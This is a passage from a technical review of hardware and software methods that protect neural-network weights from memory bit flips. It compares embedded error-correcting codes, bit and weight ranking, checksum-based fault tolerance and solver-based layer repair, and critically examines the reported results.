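*SANAI* argues that the assumption fits both lowered voltage and RowHammer. It fits RowHammer reasonably well, since an attacker targets the weights that matter most. It is harder to accept for lowered voltage, which affects a whole memory, so the carriers would stay free of errors only if they sat in a separate memory at normal voltage. The carriers are the larger part of the model, and a designer with that much reliable memory could simply put the fragile layers there.

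One experiment drops the assumption and flips bits in the carrier layers at the same rate. When the check bits of each codeword were scattered over the carriers, ResNet-18 kept 93.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a BER of 6 per cent and 89.3 per cent at a BER of 12 per cent. Storing the check bits in sequence reduced accuracy at the higher rate to 78.8 per cent.

These figures don't fit the theory well. Scattering breaks up clusters of errors, but it can't lower the average number of flips per codeword, which is already too high at 12 per cent. If the flips are independent, as they are meant to be in this test, the layout shouldn't matter, so a gap of ten points suggests clustering or chance. The classifier tests used one fixed random seed per error rate, so chance is a real possibility.

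The results for language models are more worrying. In their accuracy tests, some of the check bits overflowed into the protected layers, where they were exposed to flips, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 77.9 to 51.9. In separate runs with clean carriers, its perplexity stayed at 7.72 at the same BER. *SANAI* attributes the difference to the overflow, but the two tests measure different things, so the overflow may not explain all of it.

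The key also helps against a deliberate attacker because it decides which weights share a codeword, so flips in neighbouring weights land in different codewords. In one attack on ResNet-18, with neighbours grouped together and a lighter code that corrects four flips per codeword, 500 chosen flips overloaded 22 codewords and cut accuracy to 10.1 per cent. With the weights scattered, no codeword took more than three of the same flips, and accuracy was 94.9 per cent.

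### What the checking hardware costs

The figure of 0.41 per cent extra chip area in *SANAI* is for a smaller code, the two-flip code from the previous section, which stores its 14 check bits in the lowest bits of 14 out of every 16 weights. A circuit between the weight memory and the multipliers tests each block as it passes. The circuit increases switching power by 0.63 per cent, adds no delay and detects every single flip. It needs 13 per cent more logic than a similar checker that keeps its check bits in a separate memory, but it saves 1.22 MB for ResNet-18, or about 11 per cent of the model.

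The circuit only detects errors. Correcting them on the spot would have needed a buffer as large as the test network's entire weight memory, so software has to repair them with the 12-flip code. The 0.41 per cent does not include this repair. The test platform was also small, a simulated 8 × 8 array of multipliers running a network of 140,384 weights, so the percentages may change on a larger chip.

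### Are the bits really spare?

A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2019 method objected that if seven out of eight weights can lose a bit without loss of accuracy, perhaps all of them can, and the designer should store a smaller network. A network that works with 4-bit weights takes 4.5 bits per weight with ordinary SECDED, compared with 8 for the "free" method. Even a 7-bit network with SECDED would take only 7.875 bits per weight.

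Guan and colleagues replied that eight bits is a good practical choice because the main software libraries for quantized networks were built around it and it preserves accuracy with little effort. The reviewer accepted this but asked them not to call 8-bit weights the most resilient choice, since they had not tested 8-bit weights against lower precisions. Their argument is sound for a chip whose memory and multipliers handle whole bytes, because a 7-bit weight would occupy eight bits anyway.

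*SANAI*'s own results strengthen the objection. With 40 per cent of an ImageNet network protected, the check bits take up nearly five of the eight bits in every carrier weight without changing error-free accuracy. If that is right, the carrier layers need only about three bits per weight. Storing them in three bits, keeping the fragile layers in eight and adding ordinary SECDED would take 5.6 bits per weight overall, making the model 30 per cent smaller. However, SECDED could not cope with error rates anywhere near 12 per cent.

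However, when *SANAI* went from 8-bit to 4-bit weights, more layers became fragile and the carriers had fewer spare bits. The check bits needed rose from about 13 to 70 per cent of the model's size, while the space available for them shrank from 62 to 18 per cent. A tightly compressed network therefore needs extra memory for this much protection.

Spare range can also protect weights without a code. *Harden Deep Neural Networks Against Fault Injections Through Weight Scaling* multiplies the weights by a constant before storing them and divides by it after reading them, which shrinks the error from any flip by the same factor. At a BER of 10^−4, this raised the accuracy of an 8-bit fixed-point ResNet50 by 54 points. Much of that gain probably comes from the fixed-point format, because its range was not fitted to the weights as it is in ordinary int8.

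The saving also depends on what else the memory holds. The same NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that activations don't follow the pattern of seven small values and one large one, so they need either a separate memory or a different layout, which reduces the 12.5 per cent saving. A data-centre GPU saves nothing, because its HBM reserves space for check bits whether or not the weights need them.

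## Which weights and bits are worth protecting?

Check bits do the most good on the few bits whose flips cause most of the damage. Choosing those bits is an optimisation problem, in which a designer tries to lose as little accuracy as possible on a fixed budget of check bits. Huang, Siegel and Jiang (2020), in *Functional Error Correction for Robust Neural Networks*, give every layer a mask, a row of ones and zeros that marks which bit positions of its weights the ECC protects. The masks have to satisfy

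(share of all bits protected) × (check bits per protected bit) ≤ budget.

One BCH code for a bit error rate of 1 per cent adds 1,469 check bits to every 6,722 data bits. Protecting a whole model with it takes 21.9 per cent extra memory, while protecting only 8 of the 32 bits in each float32 weight takes 5.5 per cent.

When flips are rare, the problem becomes much simpler. Let d be the accuracy lost when one particular bit flips on its own, and p the BER. Then

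expected loss ≈ p × (the sum of d over all unprotected bits).

Every protected bit adds the same overhead, so the best plan is to rank the bits by d and protect them from the top until the overhead reaches its limit. But at high error rates the flips interact, so the designer has to compare whole sets of masks. ResNet-18 has 21 layers with weights, and each layer has a 32-bit mask in float32, so there are 2^672 possible sets.

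Even the simple plan needs d for every bit, which nobody can measure on a large network. The convolutional layers of VGG19, an image classifier, hold 20 million float32 weights, or 640 million bits, and each bit needs its own experiment. In *Aspis* (2024), Schmedding, Yang and colleagues ran more than 26,000 such experiments, which took just over six years of machine time, or about two hours each. At that rate, testing all 640 million bits would take nearly 150,000 years, and testing only the top exponent bit of each weight would take 4,600 years. A random sample of 1,000 flips gives a fair estimate of the average damage but leaves nearly all the bits unranked.

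### Ranking bits without testing them all

The substitute that needs the least computation is *SANAI*'s method of damaging one layer at a time. It takes only a few experiments per layer, but it assumes that all weights in a layer matter equally and that damage in one layer doesn't change the effect of damage in another.

A learned predictor works at the finer scale of individual bits. Traiola, Kritikakou and Sentieys (2023), in *A machine-learning-guided framework for fault-tolerant DNNs*, flipped about 2.1 million random bits in each version of ResNet-18 and recorded which flips reduced accuracy by more than the user would tolerate. They then trained a random forest, a vote among many decision trees, to predict the result for all the other bits. The forest uses the weight's sign, the bit position, the layer and the channels that the weight connects. Because it doesn't use the weight's size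 or its position within the filter, it makes the same prediction for a given bit position in any two weights of a 3 × 3 filter that share a sign, however different their sizes.

The Taylor criterion comes from pruning, the removal of weights that a network can do without. It uses the gradient g, the rate at which the network's error on a set of examples changes as a weight w changes:

importance = (g × w)².

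Removing a weight changes it by w, so g × w is a straight-line estimate of the effect. One backward pass, as used in training, gives g for every weight. The estimate is accurate only for small changes, and the change from an exponent flip is not small. It may still rank float weights in roughly the right order, because turning a given exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies any ordinary weight by the same factor. In int8, flipping a given bit adds or subtracts the same amount whatever the weight, so g alone should be a better guide. g × w also gives a weight of exactly zero no importance, although flipping the top exponent bit turns a float zero into 2.

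In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent proposes a mask for each layer, a simulation flips bits that the masks leave unprotected, and the agent receives a reward that rises with accuracy and falls with the number of check bits. Because the agent tries whole sets of masks, it can account for interactions between layers. But it tunes the masks to the simulated error rate, and every weight in a layer gets the same mask.

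### What the agents chose

Huang, Siegel and Jiang tested their agent on ResNet-18 with small photographs and on VGG16 with handwritten digits, at a BER of 1 per cent. Their baseline protected the same number of leading bits in every layer. In float32, ResNet-18 needed 4.5 per cent extra memory to keep its accuracy with the baseline and 3.9 per cent with the agent, a reduction of 14.3 per cent. Most of the benefit came from the simpler method of protecting only the leading bits, which cut the extra memory from 21.9 per cent to 4.5 per cent. The agent saved about another 0.3 MB.

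The agent often skipped the second and third exponent bits and protected lower ones instead. In a trained network those two bits are nearly always 1, and flips from 1 to 0 do little harm. The next three exponent bits are more often 0, and flipping one to 1 can multiply the weight by 65,536, 256 or 16, depending on the bit. How much protecting an exponent bit helps therefore depends on how often it is 0 as well as on its position. With 8-bit fixed-point weights, choosing bits this way gave no advantage, and an agent that could only protect leading bits did about as well and sometimes better.

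Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Applying Reinforcement Learning to Protect Deep Neural Networks from Soft Errors*, trained a similar agent on int8 weights. For one layer of a small digit classifier, the agent protected the bits worth 128, 16 and 4 but not those worth 64 and 32. This is almost certainly not the best choice, because flipping a bit worth 64 changes the weight 16 times as much as flipping one worth 4. The agent probably made it because each search during training ended as soon as it found a set of protected bits that met the accuracy target.

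The agent's masks gave the best accuracy in their comparison. With an error setting of 20 per cent in the fragile layers of ResNet-18, which scores 89.6 per cent without faults, the results were:

| Protection | Accuracy (%) | Redundancy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 0 |
| Leading bits | 66.6 | 56.2 |
| Hamming code | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| Agent's masks | 80.8 | 51.3 |

The Hamming code and the leading-bit scheme both scored slightly higher at the 20 per cent setting than at 10 per cent, so differences of a point or so are probably noise. The 20 per cent setting can't mean that a fifth of all bits flipped. The unprotected network still scored 63 per cent at the 10 per cent setting, whereas Guan and colleagues saw an int8 ResNet18 lose 73 points at a bit error rate of 0.1 per cent.

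Training was also slow. Finding masks for all of ResNet-18 took 7.5 days on a laptop graphics chip, or 4.2 days when the agent reused what it had learned on one layer, while a rule such as "protect the top two bits" needs no training.

### Building the choice into the number format

*UniCASE* (Hassan and Rehman, 2026) replaces the search with a fixed 16-bit format that has 11 data bits (a sign, a bit that selects one of two size ranges, four exponent bits and five mantissa bits) and 5 check bits. Five check bits give 32 syndromes, fewer than the 46 needed to correct every single flip and every run of two or three neighbouring flips in 16 bits.

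The code assigns its syndromes, the check results used to identify errors, according to how much damage a flip in each bit does. Flips in the sign, the range bit or the top two exponent bits reduce accuracy by up to 80 per cent, so those four bits and the check bits get full correction, including of two or three adjacent flips. The next four bits get correction of single flips only, and the last three mantissa bits get none. The encoder and decoder need up to 30 per cent fewer XOR operations, the basic logic step in such codes, than they would if every bit had full correction.

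Without faults, converting three image classifiers to the format lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points. At BERs from 10^−8 to 10^−6, the format kept accuracy higher than two earlier formats with embedded check bits. However, a BER of 10^−6 flips only about 350 bits across ResNet18's 11 million words, so two independent flips almost never land in the same word. At these rates, nearly any code that corrects single flips would do well. The format's extra correction strength matters only for the neighbouring flips that Hassan and Rehman deliberately added, which were about 3 per cent of the total.

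The format can fail to correct two flips that are not adjacent. For example, if the sign bit and the second exponent bit both flip, the syndrome is the same as for a single flip in the last check bit, so the decoder changes the check bit and leaves both errors in place.

Hassan and Rehman also converted five language models, but tested them only without faults. Two of the five scored 43 and 46 per cent on two-choice tests, which is worse than guessing, so their unchanged scores after conversion are not evidence that it is harmless.

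### Bit planes in high-bandwidth memory

The same idea has been extended to the HBM of data-centre GPUs, but there the aim is to make memory cheaper. HBM costs 5 to 10 times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, partly because manufacturers must reject chips with too many unreliable cells. If the processor's memory controller corrected more errors, manufacturers could sell less reliable chips at a lower price.

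Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, propose storing numbers in bit planes. The memory keeps the top bits of a block of numbers together, then all the second bits, and so on. The controller can then apply a strong code to some planes and none to others. To find which planes matter, they flipped bits in one field at a time in three bfloat16 language models. The table gives the worst result among the three models at a BER of 10^−3, as a percentage of normal accuracy, on MMLU and on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physics.

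| Field with flipped bits | PIQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 61.7 | 38.1 |
| Sign | 97.3 | 84.2 |
| Mantissa | 96.8 | 94.0 |

Exponent flips probably reduced the models to guessing, since random guessing gets half of PIQA and a quarter of MMLU right. Protecting only the exponent used the memory's bandwidth more efficiently than protecting every bit, by up to 12.6 percentage points. But the headline claim that models keep at least 94 per cent of their normal MMLU accuracy matches only the mantissa row of the results. If the sign is left unprotected, accuracy can fall to 84 per cent of normal. The sign takes up only one of the sixteen bit planes, so it seems well worth protecting too.

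In December 2025, Xie, Ma and colleagues described a fuller design in *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference*. It gives each 32-byte block four check bytes, enough to repair two wrong bytes. A second code, spread over 2 KB, rebuilds any block that the first cannot repair. In simulation, Llama-3.1-8B generated 139.3 tokens a second with today's ECC inside the memory chips, which uses no bandwidth, and 110.1 with the two-level code on every bit plane. With only half the planes protected, such as the exponents, speed rose to 122.8 tokens a second, and accuracy on PIQA was 98.4 per cent of normal at a BER of 10^−5 and 95.3 per cent at 10^−3.

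Sign flips did little harm on PIQA, so MMLU would have been a harder test. A BER of 10^−3 is about three million times what data-centre memory would reach in a month at the highest field rate in the second section, so the scheme makes sense only if cheaper, less reliable memory becomes available. The cost argument depends on the reasonable assumption that looser limits let more chips pass, but it includes no estimate of the saving.

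Mubarik and colleagues use three levels of protection: SECDED for the sign and exponent, single-flip correction for the high mantissa bits, and nothing for the lowest mantissa bits. Their design tags each line of memory with its data type. The memory controller needs some such label because it also handles integers and program code, in which the lowest bit may matter as much as the highest.

### Choosing whole weights

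Protecting only certain weights requires a map of which ones are protected, and the map can take more memory than the check bits it saves. Protecting the same bit positions in every weight avoids this. Traiola and colleagues add one bit per weight to record whether the weight is critical, and give only the critical weights a code that corrects single bit flips. They report saving up to 79 per cent of ECC memory, and 61 per cent on average, for LeNet-5 and ResNet-18 in four number formats. The table shows the extra memory for ResNet-18, in per cent, when the user tolerates a loss of 0.5 points. The last column shows the ordinary (72,64) code for comparison.

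| Format | Separate code for every weight | Critical weights plus map | (72,64) code on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 18.8 | 16.6 | 12.5 |
| 32-bit fixed point | 18.8 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| 16-bit fixed point | 31.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 50.0 | 15.0 | 12.5 |

The savings depend on comparing the selective scheme with a baseline that gives each weight its own short code, which has a high memory overhead. Compared with the ordinary code, the scheme uses less memory for 16-bit and 32-bit fixed point but more for the two formats that networks use most. For 8-bit weights, the map alone adds 12.5 per cent. Traiola and colleagues report the memory saved but not the accuracy of the protected networks under faults.

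In their float32 results, the forest marked about 72 per cent of ResNet-18's weights as critical, because a flip can make nearly any weight huge. Of the flips they injected, 8.4 per cent reduced accuracy by more than half a point and 8.2 per cent by more than ten points, so a float flip tends to do either almost nothing or great harm. In 8-bit fixed point, only 5 per cent of the weights were critical, and 4.2 per cent of flips reduced accuracy by more than half a point and 0.4 per cent by more than ten. Selecting bits therefore suits floating-point weights, and selecting weights or layers suits integers, provided that the map of what to protect takes little space, as a map of whole layers does.

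Schmedding and colleagues did select individual float32 weights. Their software, Aspis, assumes that SECDED already handles single flips and aims at the double and triple flips that it cannot repair. It ranks the weights by the Taylor criterion, stores two spare copies of the top ones and takes a majority vote before each batch of images. To test the ranking, they flipped two random bits in a single weight and counted how often the network then misclassified nearly every image:

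| Network | Random weights (%) | 100 largest weights (%) | 500 weights with the highest Taylor scores (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 5.3 | 1 | 98 |
| Inception v3 | 2.7 | 12 | 65.4 |
| ResNet50 | 2.0 | 4 | 71.4 |

Ranking weights by Taylor score found far more dangerous weights than ranking them by size. But the 98 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with bits being flipped at random positions. About half of all random pairs of bits lie entirely in the mantissa, where flipping them can at most double or halve the weight, and one weight being wrong by a factor of two should not ruin VGG19. The flips may have been concentrated in damaging bits, or the count may include milder errors.

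Tests on random weights, however, suggest that protecting a small group of weights leaves many critical ones exposed. Two random flips hit the top exponent bit in 6.3 per cent of trials. If VGG19 failed in 5.3 per cent of trials, most of its weights are probably critical when that bit flips. In Aspis's own test with random faults, the failure rate of Inception v3 fell only from 2.7 per cent to 2.5 with 1 per cent of the weights protected, and to 2.2 with 10 per cent. Aspis prevented every failure when faults struck the top-ranked weights, and crashes in a driving simulation fell from 12 per cent to none, but in both tests all the weights struck had spare copies.

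Protecting 1 per cent of ResNet50's weights with spare copies slowed inference by 1.4 per cent and took about 25 MB, twice what SECDED would need for all the convolutional weights. The sparse format used for the copies appears to store four 8-byte coordinates with every 4-byte weight, which would explain the size almost exactly.

*Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) ranks the weights of binary language models by how critical they are. Each weight is a single bit, so choosing which weights to protect also determines which bits to protect. At a BER of 10 per cent, protecting the most critical 5 to 20 per cent of the weights improved accuracy. More than 70 per cent of the critical weights were in the two MLP matrices, but these matrices hold two-thirds of all the weights, so knowing which matrix a weight is in hardly helps identify the critical ones. The critical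 weights are scattered across each matrix, so the paper treats its accuracy figures as an upper limit for practical designs.

### Does a ranking last?

A ranking depends on the examples used to compute it. Aspis computes its scores on the test images and runs its fault experiments on images from the same set, so the results don't show how well the ranking works on new inputs. In a language model, a ranking based on English prompts could mark the embedding weights for Thai tokens as not worth protecting.

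Retraining changes the ranking too. Schmedding and colleagues found that the top 1 per cent of weights only partly overlapped between networks trained on ImageNet and the same designs trained on CIFAR-10. In ResNet50, the important weights were mostly in the early layers after training on CIFAR-10 and in later layers after training on ImageNet. Fine-tuning is a smaller change, but none of these studies ranked a network's weights before and after fine-tuning. Recomputing Taylor scores takes only one more backward pass, so an engineer can do it after every update, but repeating days of reinforcement learning is harder to justify.

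Bit positions are more stable, but they also need checking. Hassan and Rehman tested an earlier bfloat16 scheme that, like Ruiz-García's, relies on constant exponent bits. Without faults, ResNet18 scored 78.5 per cent on CIFAR-100 with this scheme, against 80.3 in float32. MobileNetV2 fell from 79.6 to 1.0 per cent, the level of random guessing, because its exponent bits were not constant.

Which bits are worth protecting also depends on the bit error rate (BER). Ko and colleagues flipped bits in one position at a time in weights and activations. Exponent flips caused collapses at a BER as low as 10^−12, while sign and mantissa flips had no significant effect until 10^−5. At 10^−8, Llama-3.2 also needed protection for exponent bits below the top one. A mask tuned at a BER of 1 per cent therefore uses check bits on positions that would hardly matter in a data centre, where errors are much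 rarer.

The hardest bits to rank are the rare ones whose flips wreck the output. In the int8 language model from the third section, roughly one bit in four million could do this. A sample of 2.1 million flips, the size that Traiola and colleagues used, would have about a 40 per cent chance of including any such bit, and a predictor can't learn a pattern from one example. Because such rare bits barely affect the average loss, a designer who wants to prevent these failures should instead minimise the chance of losing more than, say, ten points of accuracy.

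One backward pass might be enough to find the weights where a flip is fatal. The fatal flips that Liu and Chen traced were in weights that all multiplied one unusually large activation. A weight's gradient is that activation times a factor from the later layers, so these weights should tend to have large gradients. The Taylor criterion could still miss some of them because it gives small weights lower scores, even though a flip in an int8 weight does just as much damage when the weight is small. Ranking int8 weights by gradient alone would avoid this, but none of these studies tried it.

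## How can checksums find and repair a corrupted layer?

A checksum tests a whole layer by adding up its numbers and comparing the result with a sum recorded earlier, so there is no need to rank the weights first. Error-correcting codes in memory stop protecting a weight once the processor has read it. A checksum can be carried through the multiplication as well, so a single test covers both a flipped bit in memory and a faulty multiplier. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced this method, called algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), for matrix operations in 1984.

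### The checksum test

A layer computes Y = WX. Each row of the weight matrix W produces one output, and each column of X holds the inputs for one token or image. Let e be a column of ones, so that eᵀW is a single row containing the column sums of W. Regrouping the product gives

eᵀY = eᵀ(WX) = (eᵀW)X.

When a layer multiplies its weights W by an input X, the column sums of the output should equal the row eᵀW times X, where e is a vector of ones. An engineer computes eᵀW once, while the weights are clean, and multiplying it by the input is a small computation. If the two results differ, an error occurred after eᵀW was computed.

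Suppose W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and X has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The weights are int8, and a particle flips one bit in the second row of W, changing the 1 (00000001) to 9 (00001001).

| | Clean | After the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (2, 1), (9, 3) |
| Rows of Y | (5, 5), (10, 5) | (5, 5), (18, 21) |
| Column sums of Y | 15, 10 | 23, 26 |
| Stored eᵀW = (3, 4), times X | 15, 10 | 15, 10 |

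The sums are now off by 8 and 16, which is the weight's error of 8 multiplied by each of its two inputs, 1 and 2. If both inputs had been zero, the test would have passed and the output would have been correct, but the wrong weight would still be in memory.

For a matrix with n rows and m columns, the test increases the arithmetic by a fraction of about 1/n + 1/m, which is less than 0.1 per cent for a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. The stored row needs about 1/n as much memory as the matrix. Measured slowdowns are much larger than the increase in arithmetic, probably because the processor also has to reread the outputs and compare the sums.

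The test protects stored weights only if the stored sum comes from clean weights. Two similar tests miss the flip in the example completely:

| Test | Sums of the output | Expected values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column sums, eᵀW stored in advance | 23, 26 | 15, 10 | error found |
| Column sums, eᵀW recomputed from the damaged weights | 23, 26 | 23, 26 | passes |
| Row sums, Ye compared with W(Xe) | 10, 39 | 10, 39 | passes |

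Both tests that pass use the damaged weight on both sides of the comparison. They would still detect a faulty multiplier, because a wrong product affects only one side. A chip with "checksum protection" can therefore fail to detect any error in its weight memory.

Even the correct version checks only one multiplication. If an earlier layer produced a wrong X, both sides of the check use it and still match. The check also doesn't cover activation functions, normalisation or anything that happens to Y afterwards.

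### Finding the bad weight

An engineer can find the row with the error by storing a second checksum, the sum of the rows after each is multiplied by its row number. In the example, it is 1 × (2, 1) + 2 × (1, 3) = (4, 7), which predicts weighted output sums of 25 and 15. The damaged output gives 41 and 47, which are too high by 16 and 32. Dividing these differences by those from the plain test, 8 and 16, gives 2 both times, so the error is in row 2. Subtracting 8 and 16 from that row of the output corrects it.

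The 9 is still in memory and will corrupt the next output too. The software can repair it by applying the same two checksums directly to the weights. The columns of the damaged W add up to 11 and 4 instead of 3 and 4, so the first column is off by 8. Its weighted sum is off by 16, and 16/8 again gives row 2. The software then replaces the 9 with 9 − 8 = 1.

For floating-point weights, recomputing the bad weight as the stored sum minus the other weights in its column works better than subtracting the change in the sum from the bad weight. If a weight has jumped to 10^37, rounding loses the other weights' contributions to the new sum, so subtracting the change would not recover the original value. The recomputed weight is accurate only to within rounding. Reloading the layer from a clean file is exact, so many systems need the checksum only to find the error.

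Two bad weights in one column can make the software repair the wrong row. If rows 1 and 3 are both off by 8, the ratio is (8 + 24)/16 = 2, so the software wrongly changes row 2. If one weight is off by 8 and another by −8, the plain checksum doesn't change, although the weighted one does. Damage spread along a row is much easier to repair, because each column then has only one bad weight and the software can repair each column separately. Two stored checksum rows are enough to rebuild an entire damaged row of W.

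### Why the test needs a tolerance

With integers, the two sides agree exactly. Floating-point hardware rounds every result, so the sides differ slightly even when nothing is wrong, and the software has to accept any difference below a tolerance.

The size of the tolerance matters a lot in low-precision formats. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0078 apart, so rounding can shift a value by up to 0.0039. If a layer has 4,096 outputs in that range, the rounding errors in their sum could add up to 16 in the worst case. But the errors are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 0.14. A tolerance of 16 would never cause a false alarm, but it would miss a flipped weight that changes an output by 10. A tolerance near 0.14 would catch that flip but often raise false alarms.

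Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, use a checksum method called V-ABFT that sets its tolerance for rounding error from the data. It uses the mean, minimum and maximum of each row to estimate how much the rounding errors are likely to vary, instead of using a worst-case figure.

A checksum can't detect flips in low mantissa bits, because they change the output by less than any workable tolerance. For example, if the weight 0.5 becomes 0.50049 and multiplies an input of 0.2, the output changes by about 0.0001. These flips also do the least harm to accuracy. Other flips can lead to NaN. Greater-than and less-than comparisons with NaN are always false, so a program that checks whether the difference is larger than the tolerance will accept the NaN. The program should instead check whether the difference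 is within the tolerance and report an error if that check is false.

### Checksums for convolutions

Image classifiers spend most of their time on convolutions, which slide small filters over a picture. Software can turn a convolution into a matrix multiplication and protect it with checksums, but the matrices are small and oddly shaped, so the checksums become a large part of the work. Zhao, Di and colleagues (2020), in *FT-CNN*, measured slowdowns of 28 to 61 per cent for this approach on four networks. It also doesn't cover the faster convolution methods that modern libraries choose.

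The test relies on a property that holds however a convolution is computed. Filtering a picture with the sum of two filters gives the same result as filtering it with each and adding the outputs. The software therefore adds up all the filters in a layer (once, in advance) and all the pictures in a batch, then convolves the two sums. The result must equal the sum of all the layer's outputs. For a batch of 64 pictures and a layer of 256 filters, this adds one convolution to the 16,384 already needed.

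If the test fails, the software tries to repair the output, starting with the method that takes the least computation. Two more checksums, weighted by picture number and filter number, can locate one bad combination of picture and filter. If the damage is wider, the software moves on to checksums over single pictures or filters, and finally to a full set of both.

Which method works depends on the kind of fault. A corrupted image spoils the outputs of all filters for that image, while a corrupted weight spoils the outputs of one filter for every image in the batch. The repair that needs the least computation therefore can't fix a corrupted weight. Software can find one by comparing the sum of the filters with the stored sum, and Zhao and colleagues then reload the weights from the model file.

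Their tests ran on ordinary processors in a supercomputer. Without errors, the checks slowed AlexNet by less than 4 per cent, VGG-19 by 4.5, ResNet-18 by 5 and the object detector YOLOv2 by 8. With an error in one layer per run, the slowdown including repairs stayed below 9 per cent. When they forced the library to use matrix multiplication, their method slowed the networks by less than 6 per cent, compared with 28 to 61 per cent for ordinary checksums.

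The results show low overhead but are less informative about detection. The researchers simulated each fault by corrupting a row or column of a layer's output, so the runs don't show how small a weight error the test can find. They also chose repair methods by assuming that faults hit images and weights in proportion to their size. But lasting errors in a server are mostly in the weights, and reloading the weight file matters more for those than repairing the output.

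### Solving for the weights

A layer's weights can also be computed from its inputs and outputs, if there are enough of them. In the 2 × 2 example, W = YX⁻¹ recovers the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) from the input and the clean output, however badly the stored weights are damaged. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) builds a repair system on this idea.

At intervals, the software runs each layer on a fixed set of pseudo-random inputs, generated from a stored seed, rather than on live inputs. It compares a few of the outputs with values recorded when the weights were correct. If they don't match, it solves a system of equations for the layer's weights. This requires the layer's correct input and output, which the software calculates from the nearest stored checkpoints, working forwards or backwards through the layers in between. The repair works only if at most one layer between two checkpoints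 is damaged, because otherwise the calculation passes through wrong weights.

The method was designed for encrypted memory and suits it well. If the ECC misses one flipped bit in encrypted data, decryption scrambles a whole block of neighbouring weights. The method can still be used because solving for the weights doesn't depend on how many of their bits are wrong.

Ponader and colleagues tested three small networks and compared their method with SECDED applied to every 32-bit weight. On a network of about 700,000 weights for small colour photographs, both methods preserved full accuracy at a bit error rate (BER) of 10^−5. At 5 × 10^−4, the network kept 80.2 per cent of its normal accuracy with their method and 16.9 per cent with SECDED. Using both preserved full accuracy at every rate tested, since SECDED removes most single flips and leaves fewer damaged layers to repair. For memory in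 normal use, the researchers assume a worst case of 75,000 errors per billion hours per megabit, taken from a field study of DRAM. After a month without repair, such memory would reach a BER of about 5 × 10^−8, a ten-thousandth of the 5 × 10^−4 used in the test.

The weak point is storage, in megabytes:

| Network | Plain backup copy | SECDED check bits | Data for the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6.68 | 1.46 | 6.81 |
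| Photographs, small | 2.79 | 0.61 | 1.51 |
| Photographs, large | 9.56 | 2.09 | 8.50 |

Solving for unknown weights requires at least as many known outputs as weights. Every weight in a fully connected layer is a separate unknown, so the stored outputs take as much space as the weights. One such layer holds 98 per cent of the digit network's weights, which is why the solver's data are larger than a backup copy. Convolutional layers need less storage because each filter produces many outputs from one picture. But for most of the convolutional layers, the researchers saved space by storing only enough to repair a limited number of weights per filter, so the software could not rebuild those layers if all their weights were lost.

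The checkpoints must be kept in reliable storage such as a disk. A device with such storage could usually keep a backup copy of the weights there instead, which repairs any number of layers exactly. Ponader and colleagues object that a backup can't detect errors, but a stored checksum for each layer could detect them using almost no extra space. Their method makes sense mainly for networks like the smaller photograph classifier, where it saves nearly half the storage.

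Rounding limits the solver as well, because small errors grow when the software solves large systems of equations. The check misses changes that barely affect a layer's output. In 21 per cent of the digit-network tests, it missed at least one damaged layer, but accuracy after repair was still 99.9 per cent of normal, so the missed errors were mostly harmless.

### Large memory faults

*Structural Coding* (Asgari Khoshouyeh, Geissler and colleagues, 2023) uses software to protect image classifiers against DRAM faults that corrupt many bits at once. Its code cut the rate of silent data corruption by three orders of magnitude compared with no protection. On average it slowed inference by 3 per cent and used 4.38 per cent more energy and 15.71 per cent more memory.

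The extra memory is slightly more than the 12.5 per cent of ordinary SECDED, but the scheme protects against a kind of damage that SECDED can't repair. The thousandfold reduction is measured against an unprotected network, so it doesn't show how much better the scheme is than hardware ECC. The memory overhead depends heavily on tuning. An earlier thesis on the same scheme, Asgari Khoshouyeh's *Structural coding* (2022), reports an overhead of up to 27 per cent, or 4.3 per cent after adjustment to a particular application.

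### Weights that add up to zero

A layer needs no stored checksum if its weights always add up to a known value. In *Repair Brain Damage*, Lu, Cho and colleagues (2026) adjust a trained layer so that the last row of its weight matrix W equals minus the sum of the other rows. Every column of W then adds up to zero, and so does every column of the output Y = WX, whatever the input X. To check the layer, the software adds up its outputs before the activation function and tests whether the total is zero, within a tolerance for rounding. Because the expected total is always zero, nobody can mistakenly recompute it from damaged weights.

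The sum shows that an error exists but not where it is. To make repairs possible, the researchers also force the weights to satisfy 500 random linear equations, each of which sets a weighted sum of the weights to zero. Damaged weights break many of these equations. The software then looks for the corrections with the smallest total absolute value that make all the equations hold again. This favours large changes to a few weights, which is what scattered memory errors look like. The search is a linear programming problem, for which well-tested solvers exist.

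In the output layer of a photograph classifier, which has 10 × 512 weights, accuracy stayed stable with up to 210 wrong weights. That is 4 per cent of the layer, about what a BER of 10^−3 would cause in float32. In a first layer of 256 × 784 weights in a digit classifier, the method also held up to 210 wrong weights, or 0.1 per cent. (The description doesn't add up here. It gives 5 to 30 errors in each of 56 groups of columns, which would make 280 to 1,680 errors in total, but the stated totals run from 70 to 420.)

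An output layer can satisfy the zero-sum rule without losing accuracy. Lu and colleagues find this surprising, but subtracting the average row from every row makes each column add up to zero and shifts the scores of all ten classes by the same amount, so neither the ranking of the classes nor their probabilities change. The rule does restrict a hidden layer, where such a shift changes what the activation function lets through, but there it determines only one row in 256.

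The 500 random equations restrict the layer more. Together with the zero-sum rule, they impose 1,012 conditions on the output layer's 5,120 weights, so about a fifth of the layer's degrees of freedom go to redundancy. Like hiding check bits in spare weight bits, this adds no parameters, but the network has to be able to do without the capacity it gives up.

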